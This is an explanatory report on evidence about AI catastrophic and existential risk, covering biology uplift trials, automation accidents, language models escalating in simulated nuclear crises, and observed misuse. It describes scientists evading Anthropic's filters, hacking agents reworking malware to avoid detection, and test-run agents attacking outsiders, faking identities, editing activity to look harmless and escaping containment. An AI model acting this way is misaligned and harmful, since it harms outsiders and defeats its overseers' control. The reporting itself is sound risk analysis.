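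Jia and colleagues arrange the skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with a supervisor and weeks without one. Following a protocol in order and on time takes weeks to months, and so does recognizing common problems. Adapting a protocol to different conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing failures that nobody has documented takes years. They accept that diagnosing such failures is a real barrier for novices. But they think the simplest route to misusing biology requires only the basic skills, which American universities teach to well over 100,000 graduates a year and which some teenagers have learned at home.

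The Active Site trial supports part of this. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to struggle with the first core task because people traditionally learn the skills it requires from a mentor. But more than half of the internet-only group completed it in eight weeks, without a mentor or AI. The reanalysis also weakens the case for tacit knowledge as the main barrier. On the second core task, more AI users failed because their plans were faulty than failed at the hands-on step.

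People who think the barrier is stronger can cite the same trial. Even with a fully equipped laboratory, supplied materials and simplified tasks, about 94 percent of participants failed to complete the core sequence. At the hands-on step of the second core task, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. Students normally learn laboratory skills from teachers who correct them, so the number of biology graduates doesn't show how easily someone could learn in secret. State weapons programs with money and trained scientists have also struggled to reproduce work that had succeeded elsewhere.

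The main disagreement is about which skills an attack would require. If Jia and colleagues are right that basic skills are enough, people could learn them in months, and a model that gives correct plans could remove much of the remaining barrier. But if an attack would run into undocumented problems, it would require judgment that takes years to develop. Outsiders can't easily check which view is right, because publicly demonstrating that the simple route works would itself be dangerous.

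Some parts of tacit knowledge may also be easier to pass on than others. A novice can't learn a movement from text, but a model that can look at a photograph of a failed experiment and explain what went wrong is doing part of a supervisor's job. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the best models were up to 90 percent better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments. According to Transformer, the institute has also said that novices with AI can succeed at difficult wet-lab tasks, but it hasn't published most of the results behind that statement. Those results could be the best evidence against Active Site's null result, or they may show only that some novices succeed with AI, as some did without it in Active Site's trial.

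### Trials still to be done

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a wet-lab trial comparing experts with and without AI, or one that gave novices any model released in 2026. AISI's online list of publications includes no such trial up to late October. Active Site's participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in the last weeks of the trial. OpenAI and Anthropic now base decisions about far better models on benchmarks, expert judgment and planning exercises, without a recent measurement of what people can do with those models in a laboratory.

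METR published lessons from the Active Site trial, written by one of the researchers who ran it. He argues that careful trials don't fit the schedules of AI companies, which often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running. He suggests a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the quicker tests companies run on each model can be trusted.

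The trial was limited more by staff than by money. It took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, which is between the estimated costs of the Virology Capabilities Test ($0.4 million) and another leading biology benchmark ($2.9 million). A trial with experts would be harder still, because there are fewer of them to recruit, success is difficult to define when the work is new, and the research would be more sensitive.

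He also warns against treating trials as conclusive, because they can underestimate what a model will eventually contribute. Participants may be slow to learn how to use a model well, and other companies may later build tools that make it more useful. The result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had tried to predict it, and some of them lowered their estimates of the risk. That was reasonable given what the trial found about the models of mid-2025, but the result has become less relevant to current models with each release.

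METR's proposal depends on companies being able to correct a mistake. If a trial finds that a model offered through a company's own service is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards within days, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable. Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. If the trial had found a large uplift from an open-weight model, people would have had months to download it by then. For this reason, the lessons also recommend that developers build and test safeguards before any trial shows they are needed.

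## Accident risks in weapons, nuclear command, finance and infrastructure

Accidents with AI in weapons, finance or infrastructure may not require any new capability, so how close they are depends mostly on how much authority people give existing systems. The risk depends on whether a system's output goes to an analyst who checks it, to an officer with a few minutes to decide, or straight to a weapon or a stock exchange. This is partly why CNAS considers the most likely AI catastrophes hard to predict.

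### Trust and coupling

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A person may act on a false alarm, or miss a real problem because the machine didn't report it. CNAS also lists the "lumberjack effect", in which more automation usually improves routine performance but leaves people less able to cope when it fails.

In a tightly coupled system, the parts depend on each other so closely that a failure can spread before anyone can intervene. A human supervisor helps little if they have no time to act or no longer expect the machine to be wrong.

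Making a machine more accurate can make automation bias worse. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a nuclear attack comes on one day in a million, and a warning system detects every attack but also raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over a million days, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and one real one. If engineers made false alarms 100 times rarer, there would still be about ten for every real one. But the false alarms would come about 270 years apart, so the officer on duty would probably never have seen one and might believe the next.

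### Accidents with simpler automation

On September 26, 1983, sunlight reflecting off clouds caused Soviet satellites to signal that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would hardly consist of five missiles, that ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and that he didn't fully trust the new system. If he had reported an attack, war would not necessarily have followed, because his superiors would still have had to decide how to respond.

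In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell nearly 1,000 points, about 9 percent, and regained most of the loss within minutes. US regulators traced much of the fall to a program selling 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. An automatic five-second pause then stopped the fall in the futures market. The program was not the only cause, and a London trader later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market that day.

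Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. An employee had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, where old code began sending unintended orders. Knight made more than 4 million trades while handling 212 customer orders. Engineers made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but nobody acted on them.

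The blackout of August 14, 2003 is a similar case in infrastructure. Alarm software at an Ohio power company failed, and the operators didn't realize it for more than an hour. As power lines went out of service, they didn't understand how serious the situation had become. The final cascade took about seven minutes, and some 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

Of these four accidents, only the 1983 alarm could easily have led to a catastrophe as CNAS defines it. The market recovered in 2010, and Knight's loss nearly destroyed one firm without bringing down others. These are also famous cases, and nobody has a comparable list of the accidents that automation prevented, so they are poor evidence of how often such failures happen, though good evidence of how they happen.

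### What carries over to modern AI

The speed and coupling carry over to AI systems because they are properties of the market or the power grid, regardless of what software people connect to it. Some of the remedies carry over too. The five-second trading pause during the 2010 flash crash worked without anyone having to understand why prices were falling, and it would work just as well in a market where many of the traders were language models.

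Knight's servers followed fixed instructions, and investigators could find the code responsible. A deep-learning model's failure cannot be traced to a single line of code, and the model may pass every test and then fail on an unusual input. The Soviet system could only report launches, while a language model could also give a fluent, persuasive explanation of why they were real, even if they were not. If many banks rely on the same few models, they may all make the same mistake at once.

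Modern AI has some safety advantages over older automation. A language model could have read Knight's 97 emails and alerted someone, and a trading program with some general knowledge might have flagged an order to sell at any price. AI's effect on the likelihood of such accidents will depend partly on whether people use it to check other systems or to replace human checkers.

### Language models in simulated crises

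Researchers can't run experiments in real nuclear crises, so they have simulated crises instead, with early evidence coming from two studies in 2024. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of imaginary countries and found that several tended to escalate. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and found that the models were more aggressive and very sensitive to how the scenario was worded. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

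In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a longer game with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models led two nuclear-armed states through crises such as a dispute over resources or the fear of a first strike. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, 21 in all.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only that model was told it was accidental.

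Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself. The table gives the share of those in which it reached each level:

| Model | Nuclear signaling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 never did, but it twice chose a lesser nuclear option that the accident rule turned into all-out war. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, takes its title from this two-to-one ratio and questions how Payne designed and interpreted the accidents. Since Payne set the accident rate himself, the ratio is not evidence of how often real accidents would start a war.

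The first column is also easy to misread. Payne's signaling category begins with alerts and posturing, but King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) equates signaling with threatening nuclear strikes. The figures for tactical use are more worrying because at that level the models used nuclear weapons in the simulated crises.

Time pressure seemed to make GPT-5.2 far more aggressive. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every game against a rival model. With a deadline, it used them every time and won six of eight games against rivals. Tests without deadlines would have made it look cautious. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

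None of the models ever made a concession, although eight of the options were concessions, including small ones. The most conciliatory move any of them chose was a return to the starting position, which made up about 7 percent of moves. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

### From a game to a command system

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object to drawing conclusions about nuclear war from such games. War games are normally used to study how people reason under pressure. A game played only by models shows how models behave, but people still seem likely to control any real nuclear conflict.

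They also offer a plausible explanation for the aggression. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials express their doubts in private. A model trained on public texts would therefore learn a distorted picture.

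Payne's design probably pushed the models in the same direction. He told them that one of the leaders was unpredictable and tolerant of risk, so some of the recklessness was part of the role. Every game ended with a winner, which made concessions look like losing. A real command system would have staff, procedures and other sources of information, and its users could choose a model trained or instructed to be more cautious.

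The main reply is that a model can affect a nuclear crisis without controlling any weapons. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that AI will matter most by changing how people think about escalation, risk and bargaining. If leaders ask a model for advice, how it reasons becomes important, and Panda and Reddie agree that these games can reveal this. Their explanation for the aggression strengthens the reply, because a bias that comes from the training data could also affect the advice a model gives outside a game.

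But an aggressive adviser is dangerous only if people follow its advice, and games between models can't measure whether they would. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) proposes using experimental war games to study how decision-support AI might affect nuclear crises. Researchers could give some teams of human players an AI adviser and others none, much as in the biology uplift trials, and compare how far they escalate. Payne's results are a good reason not to assume that a model will be cautious, but they provide almost no basis for estimating the probability of a war until someone runs such an experiment with current models and experienced officials.

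### How much authority AI has now

How much authority AI systems have is harder to find out than how capable they are, because armies and trading firms have good reasons to keep their use of AI secret. In 2024, CNAS described the integration of AI into high-risk fields as largely in its early stages. That is now doubtful for military intelligence and targeting. In 2025, NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that uses AI to combine intelligence and help staff identify targets.

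General-purpose models may have gone further into military operations. According to a newsletter's timeline, *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, US forces used Claude through Palantir on classified networks during the January 2026 operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. This is weak evidence about how much authority Claude had, because "used" could mean anything from summarizing reports to recommending targets. The timeline also includes a memo in which Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, demanded AI "free from usage policy constraints" set by companies. Those policies are one of the few limits on military use that come from outside the military.

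Governments seem more reluctant to hand over authority to AI in nuclear command than in any other field. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That still allows AI to sort satellite data or draft options, either of which could influence the decision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), sponsored by the State Department, examined how connecting AI to nuclear command and communications could threaten stability between nuclear powers. How far any country has integrated AI in this way remains largely classified.

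In finance, firms let programs trade without human approval of each order long before modern AI. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority found that 75 percent of financial firms were using some form of AI, but that only 2 percent of uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The survey covered uses ranging from customer service to fraud detection, so the 2 percent figure is weak evidence about trading in particular. It is unclear how much of their existing trading software firms are replacing with models that are harder to predict.

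Power and water companies can use AI to forecast demand or predict equipment failures, which is much less dangerous than letting it operate the equipment. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies in the United States and several allied countries published guidance on adding AI to industrial control systems, urging operators to keep people overseeing it. There is no comparable public count of plants that let AI operate equipment directly. Deliberate attacks on these systems are a separate danger, which people using AI may increase even where the operators use none.

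### What the United States and China have said

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that this was not a formal agreement and neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. Each thought the policy was in its own interest. This makes the statement more durable in one way, because neither side gains an excuse to abandon it if the other cheats, but it also means the statement may have changed little.

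Formal talks on AI then stopped until 2026. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, both governments published nearly identical commitments, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. They established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI ("super intelligence" or SI in the American text) and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

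Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. His words, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), describe at least two different commitments. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, but the others might not.

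The agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's view that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", but doesn't mention military or nuclear decisions. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, jointly declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, as Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports. Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) does not include AI in its list of what the three agreed on.

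*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither Washington nor Beijing has explained how the November understanding will work. Even a written version would need to define human involvement. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved, but automation bias makes that approval a weak check. Petrov was a useful check in 1983 because he had some time, a second source of information and reasons to doubt the machine. Compliance would also be hard to verify, since a country can move a decision from an officer to a computer without changing anything visible by satellite.

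The incident channel requires less trust. In Payne's game, when a model's move escalated by accident, that model was told it was an accident, but its opponent was shown only the attack. A channel between governments would at least let one side explain an accident quickly and the other compare the explanation with what happened next. The September texts don't define "incident", so it is unclear whether the channel would cover an accident involving a weapon.

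## Misuse and accidents observed so far

Spies and criminals have used AI agents to break into real organizations, and scientists have used Claude for research that could also help somebody make a biological weapon. During tests, agents have attacked outsiders without being told to. None of these events was a catastrophe as CNAS defines it, but they show things that planned tests leave out, such as how people choose to use AI and how well ordinary defenders cope.

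### Espionage and theft

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that some of the intrusions succeeded and that Anthropic banned the accounts. *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* (Underhill, 2025) reports that AI did up to 90 percent of the intrusion work. The campaign appears to be the first documented case of large-scale espionage run mainly by AI agents.

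The 90 percent figure measures labor, and a state with skilled hackers could have put more people on the job instead.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people picked the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Criminals and lone individuals had adopted this method by then.

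In one case, a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage went after more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, stole the software kit for a drone's vision system, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. When security software detected the group's malicious programs, AI agents reworked them until they were no longer detected. Defenders normally slow attackers down by learning to recognize their tools, but Anthropic thinks this may now gain them much less time.

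Anthropic also found suspected members of ShinyHunters, a loose criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and got into airline systems that held records on tens of millions of passengers. One breach of a software company gave them data from about 200 of its customers. In another case, they used a single stolen credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. After breaking into an energy company, they claimed they could control the current in electric-car chargers in people's homes. If true, this was the closest any of these thefts came to an attack on infrastructure.

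Thefts like these can hurt millions of people and still fall far short of a catastrophe. It is hard to tell how much of the harm AI caused, because there is no control group and ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts. Anthropic judges AI's contribution by how fast, how widely and how deeply the attackers operated, which requires guessing what the same people would have managed without AI.

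Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The models' safeguards may explain this, but so may timing, because Anthropic released Fable to the public only in June. The thefts therefore show what people can do with weaker models than those that now score highest on hacking tests.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

On November 3, Richard Horne, head of the UK's NCSC, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software companies were already finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks using such flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) described a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since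 September. Both accounts could be true if news of attacks takes weeks to reach the agency, or if attacks rose less than the number of known flaws.

The attackers used programs meant for authorized security testing to let AI agents run ordinary hacking tools. Many combined these programs with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the agency, the agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than human attackers, and cost little to run on a large scale. But they exploited only familiar weaknesses, using tools that a typical attacker could already get, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of this activity. Defenders could also detect the attacks easily, though the agency warned that this might change. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked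 Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network.

Attackers can still do a lot of damage with old security weaknesses. Many organizations have been able to leave these unfixed for years because few attackers had time to look for them. A person trying an attack by hand may give up if it works against only one company in 1,000, but an AI agent can try it on every company in a country, so the number of attempts matters more than the skill behind each one.

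NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says that AI makes attackers faster and more efficient but is unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. This is somewhat reassuring about the risk of catastrophe, because a criminal who wants a ransom has no reason to black out a country, but less so for states that already want the ability to do that.

One of the few hard numbers comes from Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose roughly eightfold, from fewer than 7 to about 52. AI may have played a part in many of these breaches, but the figure covers all unauthorized access. A single breach at a company that serves many others can also produce many reports.

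On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). In an earlier alert, the FBI said that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of the programs the NCSC later identified. Attackers reportedly used the same program to compromise the European Commission in October.

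The December warning is more relevant to the CNAS argument than the thefts are, because an attack on infrastructure is a more plausible route to a catastrophe than the theft of passenger records. But "targeting" can mean anything from scanning a water company's website to reaching the controls of its pumps. The FBI warned of attempts but did not report that anyone lost power or water.

### Research that could lead to weapons

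Anthropic's September report also describes five cases in biology. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence that people may have misused its product to develop biological weapons. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does "not assert that they intended harm".

The first case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's filters blocked requests for help with a grant application. The application proposed research at a military institute that would alter a virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic traced the requests to an unauthorized service that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not operate. It banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and rerouted biology requests to other, more permissive models. The virus research also continued, and Claude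 helped edit the write-ups.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how an animal virus adapts to mammals. The filters restricted this work to Anthropic's weakest models, which the company estimates gave limited, mostly clerical help. In the third, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on how certain viruses evade the immune system. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

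The last two cases concerned toxins. Anthropic's filters hardly interfered because the company had designed them to keep novices from making known weapons, and these scientists were studying new molecules that might become medicines or poisons. Anthropic later banned the accounts for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude.

Across the five cases, the filters stopped some requests, but Anthropic discovered other work only after Claude had helped with it. Anthropic considers the cases evidence that researchers linked to "state actors of concern" routinely evade its controls, but says they are not evidence that an attack made possible by Claude is imminent. Nor should the cases be described as five attempts to make a weapon. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian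 science.

These scientists had laboratories, training and, in several cases, state support, so they were very different from the novices in most uplift trials. Anthropic points out that anyone who openly says they want to cause harm is probably not very sophisticated. A skilled group can describe its work as vaccine research, and its own scientists may believe this. The Soviet biological weapons program employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. A company that reads only the conversations may therefore be unable to tell a weapons program from a medical one.

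The intent was much clearer in some of the six cases involving conventional weapons. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. But the group had built simulation software that runs without Claude before the company banned the accounts, so it kept some of what it had gained.

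In another case, a team of Russian freelancers designed a swarm of attack drones that could select targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. They tested the system in simulation and loaded some of its code onto real hardware. Government agreements to keep humans involved in military decisions would do little to restrain such a small private team.

### Agents that attacked outsiders during tests

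Nobody intended the two most serious accidents with AI agents made public in 2026. Both happened in July, during tests of hacking ability.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents were supposed to attack a simulated network, but they had internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions, across ten runs, that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

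In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving the code, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from the behavior, but it thinks some of the attempts came close to succeeding and failed only because people were alert. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

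The setup explains part of this. A mistake in the instructions made some tasks look impossible to solve within the intended limits, and nobody had specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But in some runs an agent behaved this way even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

Mythos 5 may also have believed that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. The institute's researchers tested this by recreating the situation without real targets. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned this way but gave invalid grounds for it. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) reported in October that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack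 rate either. These results count against the explanation that the model had simply mistaken reality for a simulation. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also stated more often that they were in a test, so it is unclear how much better they would behave outside one.

OpenAI's accident did more damage. Its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, while trying to solve the tasks in ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The agents were not supposed to have access to the open internet, and those with different tasks were supposed to work separately, but they found ways onto the internet, exchanged messages and divided up the work. Starting on July 10, they used exposed credentials to get into Hugging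 Face's systems, ran code on dozens of its servers, and obtained some private data.

The agents were looking for answers to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI had never seen any of its models solve. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Most agents already had the correct answer to their task but had read that the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores. In its reasoning, one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized", then weighed the risk against the goal.

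Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected servers and replace its credentials, but it found no sign that the agents had altered public models or data sets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The agents also copied some private test data to a public page. OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also entered four accounts on other services. The incident harmed outsiders, but on the scale of an ordinary data breach.

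Like Knight Capital with its 97 emails, OpenAI had earlier warnings but did not act on them in time. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand how significant this was. They repaired the system and restarted the tests, and agents were back on the internet by July 8. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16, three days before an OpenAI alert led the company to its own agents.

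AISI staff could readily stop the agents and ended the runs within an hour of noticing, so that case was not a loss of control. OpenAI's case comes closer because the agents got around a fix meant to contain them, but OpenAI stopped the tests and deactivated the research model once it understood what was happening.

Both accidents happened with safeguards reduced, in conditions that ordinary users never get, so they are limited evidence about public products. But developers run their most capable models in such conditions first. OpenAI called its accident a "warning shot" and said that many other models, including open-weight ones, would soon be as capable.

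Anthropic also disclosed that summer that Claude had hacked three companies, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. On December 4, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) notes that some lawyers think the EU's AI Act does not cover this kind of testing because of a research exemption. If they are right, the act would apply to models that companies sell but not to the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

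### What incident records leave out

A company can see only the activity on its own service, and Anthropic's cases show how easily people move elsewhere. The unauthorized biology service switched to other models, and a Chinese researcher who built software for targeting air defenses connected it to a model running on an internal network. As open-weight models improve, more misuse may move to them, so companies may report less of it even as the total grows.

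Misuse that succeeds in secret is also the least likely kind to appear in the record. Spies and weapons programs try never to be noticed, whereas a criminal demanding a ransom has to contact the victim. Accidents can go unnoticed too. After its July incident, AISI began auditing earlier tests for similar behavior it might have missed.

Published cases can also exaggerate the problem. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and doesn't present them as typical. It also had a commercial interest in its public image. WDBO, an American radio station, noted that the company was planning to sell shares to the public and that its report came out two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over safety concerns. A developer may benefit from looking vigilant or from having its models look powerful, but it may lose customers by admitting that its product helped cause harm.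 Developers therefore have reasons both to overstate and to understate the problem, so it's hard to know which way to correct.

The evidence on the accidents is stronger than the evidence on misuse because more than one organization examined the accidents. Hugging Face had investigated the break-in before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's first account gave so little detail that Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called for "far more details", as Forlini (2026) reported on July 24 in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. OpenAI published a full technical report about a month later, and METR and the research group Redwood Research released their own investigation the same day. Outsiders cannot verify most of what Anthropic reported about its five biology cases because it withheld the names of the institutions,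 countries and biological agents. It had good reasons to withhold them, since naming the scientists could endanger them.

The public record contains no mass-casualty attack that AI made possible. For such a rare event, this is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose the chance of an attack is 2 percent a year. The chance of two years in a row without one is then about 96 percent (0.98 × 0.98). If the chance of an attack were only 0.1 percent a year, it would be 99.8 percent. Two years without an attack therefore barely help distinguish a risk of 2 percent from one that is 20 times smaller. At 2 percent a year, a period without an attack would have to last about 150 years before its probability fell below 5 percent.

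Years without an attack are evidence against very high estimates of the risk. If the chance of an attack were 50 percent a year, there would be only a 25 percent chance of two years passing without one. But the newest capabilities haven't existed for two years. OpenAI first rated a model Critical for hacking in September 2026. At a risk of 2 percent a year, there would be a 99.5 percent chance of no catastrophe in three months, so three months without one is little evidence against a risk of that size.

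## How close the capabilities behind existential risk are

Drexel and Withers compared the capabilities behind catastrophes with those an AI system would need to end civilization or the human species. It is harder to tell how close AI systems are to the second group, because there is no past event to work backward from and most of the relevant tests are only a few years old.

### What an existential threat would take

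Most accounts of how AI could cause human extinction involve a loss of control that people can't reverse, and they usually assume that the AI would need five capabilities. It would have to plan and act on its own for a long time, adjusting its plan as people reacted. It would have to evade oversight, since developers could stop a plan they noticed early. It would have to self-replicate, meaning copy itself to other computers and keep running there, because a developer can delete a model that exists only on the developer's machines. It would also have to resist shutdown, by disabling the off switch or making people unwilling to use it. The fifth capability, automating AI research, could supply the other four, because AI systems that build their own successors might gain abilities faster than people could learn to control them.

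An existential event could happen without some of these five capabilities. Governments might voluntarily hand power to AI systems, or a person might use an obedient model to make an extremely deadly weapon. Hacking and biology would probably matter in both catastrophic and existential events, so the case for a gap depends mainly on the five.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) judged that AI systems at the time could not cause a loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. The report defines loss of control as having no clear path to regaining it, so an agent that ignored its operators for a day wouldn't count. The review predates all models released in 2026, including Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra.

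### Working alone for longer

AISI took the method for its hacking horizons from METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the task length at which a model succeeds 50 percent of the time, based on more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled professionals were timed on most of these tasks. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

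In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July, Wiblin says the horizon doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled every four months since. If the horizon was 16 hours in May 2026 and keeps doubling every four months, it will reach a working month (about 170 hours) in mid-2027 and a working year (about 2,000 hours) in September 2028. Nobody knows how much work taking control from humanity would require, but it would probably be at least a year of one expert's work.

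Some of the past growth in AI time horizons may have been easier to achieve than it looked. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on the recent part, because above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length.

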